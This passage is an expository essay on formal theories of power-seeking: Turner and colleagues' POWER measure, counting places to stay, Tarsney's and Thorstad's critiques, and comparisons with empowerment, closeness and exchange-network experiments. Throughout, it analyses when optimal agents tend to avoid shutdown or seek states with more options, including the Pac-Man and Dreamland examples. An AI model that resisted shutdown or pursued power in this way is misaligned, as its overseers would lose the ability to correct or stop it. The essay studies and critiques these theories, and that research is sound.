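POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s), the reward of s itself, is subtracted from it. The remaining sum would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns it into an average per step. E is the average over reward functions. From A the agent can only stay, so A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. B has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

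When γ is near 0, degree determines POWER exactly. Only the next state's reward then matters, so POWER is the average of the highest of n random rewards, where n is the number of states the agent can reach in one step. For uniform rewards this is n/(n + 1), which rises with each additional reachable state. On the line of five states, with staying included, the ends have a POWER of 2/3 and the other three states have 3/4. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of all five approaches 5/6, because the agent can reach every state from every other. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ.

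### Counting the places to stay

The April 2020 version of the paper contains a simple rule for long-sighted agents. It concerns *undominated* courses of action, those that are the single best choice for at least one reward function and discount rate. Switching back and forth between two states is dominated if the agent could remain in either, because staying in the better one is always at least as good. Suppose that every undominated course from the start ends in a state where the agent remains, and that the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Then, as γ approaches 1, the share of reward functions that lead the agent to a given group of these states approaches

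(number of such states in the group) / (number of all such states the agent can reach).

A long-sighted agent goes to the place to stay with the highest reward, because what it collects on the way is negligible compared with what it collects by staying there. The rewards of these places all come from the same distribution, so each place is equally likely to be the best, whether high rewards are rare or common. If ten of eleven places to stay lie behind one door, the agent goes through that door for 10/11 of reward functions.

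Both conditions are necessary. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the best places often tie. In the fork above, Turner and colleagues find that state A then gets a share of 10/24 instead of 1/3, however far-sighted the agent is. Counting places also gives the wrong shares when the agent can loop through several states. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two states or circle forever between two others where it cannot stay. Circling earns the average of two rewards, which is less likely to be extreme than a single reward. With uniform rewards, the loop is best for 7/24 of reward functions, or 29%, rather than a third.

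The rule makes it easy to construct a case in which betweenness gives the wrong prediction. From a starting state, the agent can either enter a corridor of ten states that leads to one terminal state, or go to a junction that leads directly to three. All moves are one-way, and the agent can stay only in the terminal states.

The first corridor state is on the path from the start to the other nine corridor states and the terminal state behind them, so its betweenness is 10. The junction is on the path only to its three terminal states, so its betweenness is 3. Yet a long-sighted agent goes to the junction for 3/4 of reward functions, because it leads to three of the four places to stay.

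This holds even when the agent is not extremely long-sighted. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the junction is optimal for about 85% of reward functions, because an agent that takes the corridor spends ten steps on mediocre rewards before it reaches the end. The junction's share falls to one half only as γ approaches 0.

Betweenness is misleading here because it counts trips that end where the agent would not stay. Nine of the first corridor state's ten points come from trips that end inside the corridor. If we count only trips from the actual start to a place to stay, that state gets 1 point and the junction gets 3, which is the correct ratio. Traffic researchers make the same correction when they weight pairs of places by the number of trips between them. But the graph alone does not determine the weights, because they also depend on where the agent starts, and the places to stay matter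 only because the agent is long-sighted.

Other measures do better on this example, but only by luck. Out-degree gives the right ratio because the junction has three outgoing arrows and the first corridor state has one. But if we put one extra state between the start and the junction, both first steps have one outgoing arrow, while the shares remain 3/4 and 1/4. Outgoing harmonic closeness puts the junction slightly ahead, with 3 against 2.93 for the first corridor state, but an eleventh corridor state would put the corridor ahead at 3.02.

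In an appendix to the 2020 version, Turner and colleagues considered centrality measures as possible definitions of power and concluded that none was suitable. They discussed two, arguing that degree ignores what the agent can do after its next step, and that closeness accounts for how far away other states are but not for how much control the agent has over its future.

The objection to degree is right except when γ is near 0 and only the next step matters. Closeness is flawed because every nearby state raises a state's score, even though the agent may be able to stay in only one of them, or in none. Both arguments are about measuring power, and a poor measure of power could still predict visits. But the corridor shows that neither degree nor closeness reliably predicts which way long-sighted agents go.

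### The line of five states

On the line, the agent can stay in any state and reach any other. A long-sighted agent that starts in a random state therefore settles in each state for 20% of reward functions. Closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality all rank the middle state highest, but the agent settles there no more often than in any other state.

Centrality matters slightly more for short-sighted agents. As γ approaches 0, the agent moves to the state with the highest reward within one step, and it stops when neither neighbour has a higher reward than its current state. Only the order of the five rewards matters, and there are 120 equally likely orders.

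An agent that starts in state 1 reaches state 2 if state 2 has the higher reward, as it does in 60 of the 120 orders. It reaches state 3 only if the first three rewards are in rising order, as they are in 20 orders. It reaches state 4 in 5 orders and state 5 in one. So it settles in state 1 in 120 − 60 = 60 orders, state 2 in 60 − 20 = 40, state 3 in 15, state 4 in 4 and state 5 in 1.

An agent that starts in state 2 goes to whichever of the first three states is best, and each is best in 40 orders. From state 3 it continues to state 4 in 10 of those orders, and in 2 of these 10 it goes on to state 5. An agent that starts in state 3 stays there in 40 orders. In another 40 it moves to state 2, and in 10 of these it continues to state 1. The other cases are mirror images.

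| Start | Settles in 1 | Settles in 2 | Settles in 3 | Settles in 4 | Settles in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| Total out of 600 | 113 | 122 | 130 | 122 | 113 |
| Share | 18.8% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

These shares have the same order as closeness, but they vary much less. The middle gets 1.15 times as many agents as an end, although its closeness is 1.67 times as high. Agents can enter an end from only one side, which lowers its share, but most of this is offset because an end has only one neighbour that could be a better place to stay.

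### Which states long-sighted agents pass

Rewards on the way are negligible for choosing where to stay, but they still decide the route. Let m be the reward of the state where the agent will end up. Each step spent in a state with a lower reward r costs the agent m − r compared with already being there. As γ approaches 1, the best route is the one with the smallest total shortfall:

(m − r₁) + (m − r₂) + …, summed over the states on the way.

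A route through two states with rewards of 0.7 and 0.8 to a destination worth 1 has a total shortfall of 0.5. A shorter route through a single state with a reward of 0.1 has a shortfall of 0.9, so the agent takes the longer one.

The line has only one route between any two states, so this makes no difference there. A long-sighted agent with random rewards goes directly to the best state, which is equally likely to be any of the five. It therefore settles in all five equally often, but passes through them in the ratio 0 : 3 : 4 : 3 : 0, the same ratio as their betweenness.

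If we join the ends of the line into a ring, the agent has a choice of routes. When its destination is two steps away, it can pass through one state in one direction or two states in the other. If rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the longer route has the smaller shortfall one time in six. Betweenness counts only shortest paths, so it leaves out these longer trips.

The shortfall can be negative. A state where the agent cannot remain may have a higher reward than any place to stay, and a long-sighted agent will then make a detour to collect that reward once.

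### When the likelier move leads to less POWER

Optimal agents can be more likely to move to a state with less POWER. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), shows this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* with a choice between college and trade school. College leads to two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go to college, so it keeps all three careers open and has more POWER. Yet if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three, because someone who wants one of the two college careers has no reason to attend trade school first.

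Turner and colleagues work out an example with the same structure for uniform rewards and γ near 1. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, the average of the best of two. The first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

In the school story, these probabilities depend on the schools having no rewards of their own. If trade school also had a random reward, an agent that liked it better than any career would go there first, even if it then went on to college. Trade school and college would then be equally likely to be the best first step. With ten college careers instead of two, trade school would be the best first step for only one reward function in six, but it would still have slightly more POWER than college (11/12 compared with 10/11).

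Optimality probability measures how often a move is optimal across reward functions, while POWER resembles the move's average value. Under most reward functions, trade school is slightly worse than the other move because it leads to the same college careers one step later. When trade school is better, it may be much better. It therefore has a higher average value, even though it is optimal less often.

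The 2020 paper contained a theorem connecting POWER to optimality probability. As Rohin Shah, a coauthor, explained in a comment on TurnTrout's post, one can divide a state's POWER among the courses that start there, according to how much each contributes. With uniform rewards, if one set of courses contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. But a course contributes only when it is optimal, so calculating its contribution requires knowing its optimality probability. TurnTrout called the result a bit tautological for this reason, and gave up on proving that agents always seek out the future states with the most power.

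A powerful state may be too far out of the way for an optimal agent to visit. TurnTrout concluded that where optimal agents go depends on where they start. This is a problem for any score, whether POWER or a centrality, that gives a state the same number regardless of the start.

### From counting to symmetry

The counting rule assumes that rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution. The 2021 version of the paper drops this assumption. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. They call the resulting set of reward functions an *orbit*. One action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many reward functions make the first action optimal but not the second as make the second optimal but not the first. This allows ties, so "most" can mean exactly half.

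The proof swaps the rewards of two states. In the corridor example, suppose a reward function makes the corridor's terminal state the best place to stay. Swapping that state's reward with the reward of one of the junction's terminal states makes the junction's state the best place instead. Different reward functions remain different after this swap, so at least as many reward functions favour the junction as favour the corridor.

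The general theorem works the same way. It requires one set of possible long-run behaviours to contain a relabelled copy of another, and some separation from the remaining behaviours. It also covers environments with chance, where a "place to stay" is a long-run distribution of visits. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man without the usual score. Walking into a ghost leads to a single terminal state that shows the final position, while a living player can still reach thousands of places to stay. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward therefore avoids dying immediately.

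A related theorem holds for every discount rate, but under stricter conditions. One branch must contain a copy of everything the agent can do in the other, with the same timing. The junction contains no copy of a ten-step corridor, so the theorem does not apply there.

The symmetry argument applies more generally than the count, but its predictions are weaker. In the corridor example, it guarantees the junction at least a tie, while the counting rule gives it 3/4. Counting every reassignment equally is also a choice, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people may be more likely to specify some reward functions in an orbit than others.

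### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no definition of power would let us rank every pair of options without knowing the agent's goal, even if the agent is perfectly rational.

His agents choose between branches of a finite decision tree and care only about the final outcome. A plan for acting in the tree gives each outcome some probability, and such a set of probabilities is a *lottery*. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the agent's goals are random in a weak sense. No outcome is favoured in advance, no assignment of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares four definitions of a wider range:

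| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | How often random agents choose X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More often than Y |
| Interiority | X extends the range of Y in every direction | Always |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More often than Y |

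Inclusion usually holds between survival and destruction, because a destroyed agent has a single lottery left and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. But most choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority rarely apply. The two permuted relations apply more often, but they also leave many pairs of options unranked.

Tarsney shows with an example that this gap cannot be closed. There are five possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other four equally likely. Option Y lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7 and leaves the others at 1/7 each. An easy-to-please agent, which values four outcomes at 1 and one at 0, can expect 1 from X by ruling out the bad outcome, but only 6/7 from Y. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and four at 0, can expect only 1/4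 from X but 3/7 from Y. So which option random agents choose more often depends on whether they tend to be easy or hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow either, so no complete ranking by power can predict the choice.

This result does not threaten the simple count of places to stay. If every move is certain, a long-sighted agent goes to whichever place it values most, however much or little it values the others. Easy- and hard-to-please agents both choose the junction 3/4 of the time, as long as no place is favoured in advance. (Permuted inclusion guarantees only a tie here, so even a correct general theorem may predict much less than a direct count.)

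The graph alone may not predict the optimal move when the agent has to weigh outcomes against each other. This happens when moves have uncertain results, when the best course is a loop through several states, or when γ is well below 1. Turner and colleagues found a deterministic example. At one fork, both moves are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², one move is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. That is about 54% at γ = 0.5 and returns to 50% as γ approaches 0 or 1. The graph is the same in both cases, so no centrality measure computed from it could predict both probabilities.

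Tarsney also argues that the gaps in the ranking matter less for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power. *Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent of the kind he considers finds it at least as good as any other position, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

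A state has the equivalent of absolute power if the agent can quickly and reliably reach every place to stay from it. Such a state would be central by almost any outgoing centrality measure. The measures are most likely to differ from the theory on ordinary states, which are near some places to stay and far from others.

### Knowing the map

The count also assumes that the agent knows which moves are possible. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Half of the actions lead left from the start, towards two terminal states that are easy to find. The other half lead right, towards three terminal states. One of these is easy to find, but only one action leads to each of the other two.

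An optimal agent that knows the whole environment goes right for 3/5 of reward functions. An agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly never discover the two hidden states. It will choose among the three it knows and go right only 1/3 of the time. The right side looks more important on the state graph, which is the same for both agents. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies the agent can find instead of the optimal ones.

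Errors in the map could also favour well-connected states. In another comment on TurnTrout's post, Vanessa Kosoy suggested calling a state powerful if paths lead from it to most other states. In a typical random graph, she argued, such a state would remain well connected even after small changes. The corridor lacks this robustness because the agent can't reach its terminal state if any one of eleven moves is blocked. If each move has an independent 5% chance of being blocked, the agent can reach that state 57% of the time, compared with 90% for any given terminal state behind the junction.

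### Dreamland and permuted rewards

Thorstad raises two objections about counting. In the first, a designer replaces an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, the symmetry theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

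Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would enter Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would see that all its states are much the same, we can predict little about their behavior from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown also fails.

The numbers change just as easily in the corridor example. If the corridor ends in nine such states instead of one, the junction leads to 3 of 12 places to stay, and its share drops from 3/4 to 1/4, although the agent has gained nothing it would plausibly care about.

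The best reply is that the theorem was not meant to count states separately when an agent has no reason to tell them apart. If the nine states always have the same reward, their rewards are not independent, and together they count as only one chance at the highest reward. The junction's share is then 3/4 again. On this view, Dreamland would attract agents only if they had different preferences about which sheep to count, so it would not be a general remedy for agents that resist shutdown.

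The reply is sound, but it requires someone to decide which states can differ in reward before counting them, and the graph doesn't contain this information. In Pac-Man, for instance, the thousands of places a living player can reach matter only if their rewards can differ.

Thorstad's other objection concerns the word "most". In one of the paper's environments, an agent can shut down or enter one of two small rooms. Thorstad gives it a reward of 3 for shutdown and at most 2 for anything else, so it shuts down. Reassigning these rewards at random leaves shutdown as the single best long-run choice in only about 19% of cases, but the agent is motivated only by the rewards it actually has.

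Reassigned values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad doubts this for intelligent agents with reasonable training. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes gives a possible set of values, but it does not follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most reassignments favor a crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit one.

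Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. But they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard. Tarsney likewise presents his random goals as a model of ignorance and does not claim that real agents' goals are anything like random.

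Under both replies, the count is a starting estimate that should change with evidence about the agent's training. If designers reliably reward shutdown, the agent will shut down no matter how many other places it could stay. The count is more useful when nobody knows what the training has taught the agent, but it is still only as reliable as the assumption that no state is favoured in advance.

Turner himself later became more critical of the theory. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post presenting the results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The same note appears on *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. His reason was that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. Reward usually adjusts a network during training,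 and the trained network need not pursue it. Follow-up work therefore moved from optimal policies to agents that training can steer towards different goals.

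## Gridworlds: closeness compared with empowerment and POWER

On the line of five states, a long-sighted agent with random rewards settles in the middle no more often than at an end. The middle may still be the best place to be, because an agent there is at most two steps from any destination, while an agent at an end may have to walk four. Researchers have studied this kind of advantage mostly in gridworlds, simulated environments where an agent moves between the cells of a grid. They have measured how useful a state is with empowerment and POWER, which are both strongly related to closeness.

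### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask in *Empowerment* whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say it is, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared how their lives might go with and without one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a way to measure this preference for having options in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. In the board game Othello, one of their examples, a player should prefer positions that allow more moves, other things being equal.

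They treat the agent's actions as a message that it sends through the environment to its own sensors. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

Eₙ(s) = the highest possible I(A; S).

A is a sequence of n actions starting from s, and S is what the agent senses after the last action. I is the mutual information between A and S, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S. It depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, and empowerment is its maximum over all possible frequencies. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has an empowerment of 0 bits, while one that can reliably bring about either of two results has 1 bit.

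In a deterministic world, this reduces to counting. The actions then settle the result completely, so the mutual information is simply the uncertainty about the result before one knows the actions. This is greatest when all possible results are equally likely, which gives

Eₙ(s) = log₂ Mₙ(s),

where Mₙ(s) is the number of different states the agent can be in after n steps. If it can also stand still, this is the number of states at most n steps away. One-step empowerment is then log₂(degree + 1), so it ranks states exactly as degree does.

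On an infinite empty grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stand still can reach 61 cells in five steps. Its five-step empowerment is therefore 5.93 bits everywhere. When Klyubin and colleagues added an immovable box, empowerment fell slightly near it, to as low as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 possible outcomes, because the agent could change the box's position as well as its own. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was again the same everywhere.

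Klyubin and colleagues also built a maze of 100 cells. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.5 to 6.4 bits and tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the others. They expected this relationship to fail if a predator entered the maze. The predator would not change the distances between cells, but an eaten agent would have zero empowerment because its actions would no longer have any effect. This is a fair objection to a graph of locations, but if the states also included the predator's position and whether the agent was alive, being eaten would be a terminal state, and its outgoing closeness would be zero as well.

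### Closeness in two large graphs

In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv compared closeness with empowerment to find out which features of a world make empowerment work. They chose closeness because it seemed conceptually most similar to empowerment.

Their first environment was the grid with the pushable box. Starting with the agent on top of the box, they followed every possible sequence of 30 actions and built a graph of the 419,121 states the agent could reach. They computed each state's closeness and compared it with 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment for the states in which the box was still in its original place.

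The other environment was a scale-free graph of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes have many links and most have few. They built it by adding nodes one at a time and linking each to three existing nodes, favoring those that already had many links. They tried horizons from two to seven steps on it.

Anthony and colleagues describe the correlation as very strong in the box world and strong in both experiments, provided the horizon is suitable. They base this on scatter plots and give no coefficient, so readers cannot compare its strength with the correlations for Wikispeedia players or road traffic.

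Some correlation is to be expected from the definitions. Where the agent can stand still and every move is certain, the total distance from a state x to all the others is

Σ d(x, y) = (N − M₀(x)) + (N − M₁(x)) + (N − M₂(x)) + …

where N is the number of states in the graph. A state three steps away is out of reach after zero, one and two steps, so this sum counts it three times. From the middle of the line, the agent can reach 1, 3 and 5 states within 0, 1 and 2 steps, and the sum is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. From an end it is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. These are the total distances that determine closeness. Closeness therefore combines the counts for all horizons, while n-step empowerment uses only one of them. Anthony and colleagues themselves expected that a local version of centrality would have correlated with closeness about as well, and they described the comparison as a "sanity check" on empowerment.

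*Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes two ways a single horizon can fail, called blindness and boredom. Blindness occurs when the horizon is too short. If the box is more than five steps away, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever the agent stands, although closeness still varies. In the scatter plots, empowerment is flat at low closeness and rises only once the box is within reach, which happens at the lowest closeness for seven-step empowerment.

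Boredom occurs when the horizon is too long. In the scale-free graph, most nodes are only a few links apart, so in seven steps the agent can reach almost every node from almost anywhere. Empowerment then approaches its ceiling of log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits, and hardly differs among the most central nodes. Two-step empowerment differs clearly among those nodes but very little among the peripheral ones. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and increasing it only if all states look alike.

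The construction of the box world may have exaggerated the match. All cells of an infinite empty grid are equivalent, but a graph grown outwards from one cell gives that cell the highest closeness, because it lies in the middle of the graph. Growing the graph from the box would therefore give cells near the box higher closeness even if the box did nothing. Anthony later repeated the experiment with the agent starting a few cells away from the box. The closeness values shifted but the pattern remained, which is reassuring, though these graphs also grew from somewhere near the box.

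The correlation would probably not hold in a more complicated world. Anthony imagines dozens of boxes spaced evenly across the middle of a grid. Closeness would be highest at the centre of the group, but empowerment would have many equal peaks, one near each box, if the agent could reach only one box within its horizon.

### POWER in mazes

POWER is the average optimal value an agent can get from a state. It uses a discount rate γ instead of empowerment's fixed horizon. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, mapped POWER in several gridworlds with help from Simon Suo. For each grid, they drew many sets of rewards uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and computed the optimal policy for each set. Gladstone AI has released the code, called POWERplay, so that others can reproduce the maps.

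In a grid of three by three cells, the centre had the most POWER. When γ is near 0, for example, POWER is n/(n + 1) for an agent with n possible next states. A corner has three, including itself, so its POWER is 3/4. A cell in the middle of a side has a POWER of 4/5, and the centre has 5/6. But the centre also has the most neighbours and the highest closeness, so this grid cannot show whether the number of neighbours or closeness matters.

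In the maze, POWER at γ = 0.01 was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. It was about the same at junctions throughout the maze, as one would expect if only degree mattered. At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a small group of cells near the centre.

Harris compares two junctions in a maze, each of which lets the agent move in three directions or stay. The bottom right corner of the maze is at least 10 steps from the first junction, while every cell is within 7 steps of the second. A short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, but a long-sighted agent has more at the second. The results were similar on an irregularly shaped grid of 220 cells, where POWER had many local peaks at γ = 0.1 and a more global pattern at γ = 0.99.

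The line shows why closeness takes over. A long-sighted agent's POWER is the average of the highest reward minus a small cost for the states it passes on the way there. On the line, the highest of five uniform rewards averages 5/6, and each state the agent passes is worth 5/12 less than the destination on average. An agent that starts at an end passes 1.2 states on average, compared with 0.6 from state 2 and 0.4 from the middle. So for γ near 1,

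POWER ≈ 5/6 − (1 − γ) × c,

where c is 1/2 for an end, 1/4 for state 2 or 4, and 1/6 for the middle. The average number of states passed depends only on the total distance to the other states. If there is only one route between any two states and the agent can stay anywhere, POWER with independent random rewards therefore ranks the states exactly as closeness does when γ is close enough to 1. On open grids the match is only approximate, because the agent can choose the route with the best rewards.

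### Why the differences shrink

| State | Closeness | 1-step empowerment | 2-step empowerment | 4-step empowerment | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 (ends) | 0.40 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 0.667 | 0.828 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.57 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 0.750 | 0.831 |
| 3 (middle) | 0.67 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0.750 | 0.832 |

Two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 at the ends of the line, log₂ 4 next to the ends and log₂ 5 in the middle, so it separates all three kinds of state. Four-step empowerment is the same everywhere, because the agent can reach any state on the line in four steps. The differences in POWER also nearly vanish when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, POWER ranks the states in the same order as closeness, but the gap between an end and the middle is only about 0.003, compared with 0.083 when γ is near 0.

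The gap shrinks because, as Turner and colleagues proved, the POWER of two states joined by a reversible move differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent in either state can step to the other and then act optimally from there. This delays its rewards by one step, which lowers POWER by at most 1 − γ. For states k reversible steps apart, the bound is k times as large. In the three-by-three grid, the centre is two steps from a corner, so at γ = 0.99 their POWER can differ by at most 0.02.

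In absolute terms, a long-sighted agent in a maze with reversible moves has almost the same POWER everywhere. Harris's maps can easily give the opposite impression, because each has its own colour scale, running from the lowest POWER on that map to the highest. A gap of 0.003 on one map can look as large as a gap of 0.083 on another. Harris points out that he compares states for an agent with a given γ, and that POWER rises everywhere as γ increases. His conclusion that POWER concentrates in fewer and fewer states is therefore about relative differences within a map.

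A good starting position still helps. On the line, a long-sighted agent that starts at an end collects about 1/3 of a unit less total reward than one that starts in the middle. This loss stays about the same as γ approaches 1, but it becomes negligible compared with the reward the agent collects afterwards.

Irreversible moves can produce differences in POWER that persist as γ approaches 1. If we remove the arrow from state 5 to state 4, an agent in state 5 has to stay there, and the state's POWER is 1/2 for every γ. The POWER of the other four states still approaches 5/6 as γ approaches 1. The bound does not apply to states 4 and 5 because the agent can move between them in only one direction.

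### When counting states misjudges control

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER measures control over the future better than empowerment does. They object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate, and they show examples where it gives odd results.

A state's empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps, n, is even or odd. For example, an agent might have to keep moving between a centre and two outer states. If it starts at the centre, it can be in either outer state after an odd number of steps, so the centre's empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it is always back at the centre, so the empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as n grows, whereas POWER always converges as γ approaches 1.

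In another example, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. In a small version, the agent can move from the start to either of two black states, and then to a red terminal state. In environment F (for "fixed"), each black state leads to a different red one. In environment C (for "choice"), the agent can go from either black state to either of the two red ones. In both environments, the agent can be in two possible states after any number of steps, so the starting state's empowerment is always 1 bit. But only in C can the agent always visit both the better black state and the better red one. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random and γ = 0.5, the starting state has a POWER of 0.667 in C and 0.617 in F.

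Defenders of empowerment have good answers to both examples. The even-odd problem disappears if the agent can stand still, as it can in the gridworlds, because the number of states it can reach then never falls as n grows. In the other example, counting the paths the agent can choose instead of its final states gives four paths (2 bits) in C and two paths (1 bit) in F. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar fix themselves. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that the effects of actions could be spread over time, and they looked at a single moment only for simplicity.

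The objection about the horizon is harder to dismiss, since γ is a property of the agent, while the person measuring chooses n. But someone who wants to predict an unfamiliar agent may not know its γ either. POWER also requires a distribution of rewards, which empowerment does not. If that distribution always puts all the reward on one terminal state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even though an agent there has no choices left.

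Empowerment also gives the right answer in the corridor example, where betweenness failed. An agent in the corridor has only one move at each step, so the first corridor state has an empowerment of 0 at every horizon. The junction leads to three terminal states, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If every path ends in a terminal state and all moves are deterministic, empowerment over a long enough horizon is the logarithm of the number of terminal states the agent can reach. The number of reachable terminal states also determines where long-sighted agents with independent random rewards go at such a fork.

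Anthony raises the separate problem that empowerment treats all reachable states as equal. Ten dead ends count for more than five states from which the agent could reach many others. A high score means the agent can bring about many different results within the horizon, but not that it will still have any control afterwards.

### Useful states and visited states

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as an agent's *potential* to change the world and note that this generally differs from the change it actually makes. A state can be useful to occupy even if agents rarely visit it. The comparison of empowerment with closeness and Harris's maps of POWER both show where it is useful to be, but neither counted how often agents with goals visited each state. Connecting usefulness with visits requires a separate argument.

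Agents don't always go to the state with more POWER or empowerment. For example, trade school has more POWER than college and, over a long enough horizon, more empowerment, yet most long-sighted agents go straight to college.

In a discussion below his post, Harris said he expects an agent to accumulate POWER first and then give it up as it commits to its goal. In a maze, for example, it would move to a central junction and then on to its destination. He proposed testing this by letting agents with different goals run and plotting the POWER of each state they visit.

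The line is simple enough to check the prediction by hand for an agent that takes the shortest path between two different states. With γ just below 1, POWER rises and then falls, as predicted, in 8 of the 20 possible trips, which are those that start on one side of the middle and end on the other. It only rises in 6 trips and only falls in 6, so the pattern depends on the agent's start and goal. Harris also suggested that an agent devoted to a single goal, such as making paperclips, should end with zero POWER. On the line, it ends with almost as much as it could have anywhere, because it can always leave again. Even in a terminal state, its POWER with uniform rewards is 1/2.

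An agent should visit useful states more often when it does not yet know its own goal. Suppose an agent on the line will learn its destination later, with all five states equally likely, and wants to get there as quickly as possible. It should wait in the middle, where the destination will be 1.2 steps away on average, rather than at an end, where the average is 2 steps. On any graph where every step takes the same time, such an agent waits in the state with the highest closeness. The agents in Turner and colleagues' theory have no reason to wait, because they already know their own rewards.

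Limited planning may have a similar effect. Replying to a comment on his post about trade school, TurnTrout distinguished an agent that discounts future reward from one that can only plan a certain number of steps ahead. He agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for the second agent. If its destination is too many steps away to plan for, it makes sense to go first to a state with many options.

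Agents also visit useful states if their designers reward them for it. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes empowerment as a motivation that encourages agents to visit states with many reachable next states. On the line, an agent that maximizes only its two-step empowerment will go to the middle and stay there. An agent that maximizes only its four-step empowerment has no reason to prefer any state, although the graph is the same.

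Anthony recorded the movements of simple agents in preliminary experiments, which show how much the cells that agents visit can vary within one environment. The agents lived on an infinite empty grid with one marked cell. A sensor gave the direction of that cell, and a fixed rule turned each of the four readings into one of four moves, which allows 256 different rules. Anthony ran each rule for ten steps from each of 121 starting cells. Agents with one rule went to the marked cell and then kept stepping in and out of it. Agents with other rules moved away from it, circled it clockwise or drifted towards the south-west.

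## Exchange networks: central people who bargained worse

On the line of five states, closeness, POWER and two-step empowerment all rank the middle first. In an experiment reported in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi had five people on a line of the same shape bargain for points. The middle person did worse than either neighbour. Sociologists had generally assumed that a central position brings power, and in communication experiments the most central person usually became the leader.

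### Twenty-four points and one deal per round

In an exchange network, a link between two people means that they may bargain with each other. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of laboratory studies by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, describes the set-up that Cook and colleagues used and later experimenters adopted as their standard. Cook and colleagues randomly assigned participants to fixed positions in the network. In each round, linked people sent offers and counter-offers about how to divide 24 points. If two people failed to agree before the time ran out, neither got anything from the other. Each person could make only one deal per round.

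Cook and colleagues gave participants little information about what the others earned, because people who can compare earnings may prefer equal splits, which would hide the effect of position. The two people at the ends of the line could also bargain with each other, but over only 8 points.

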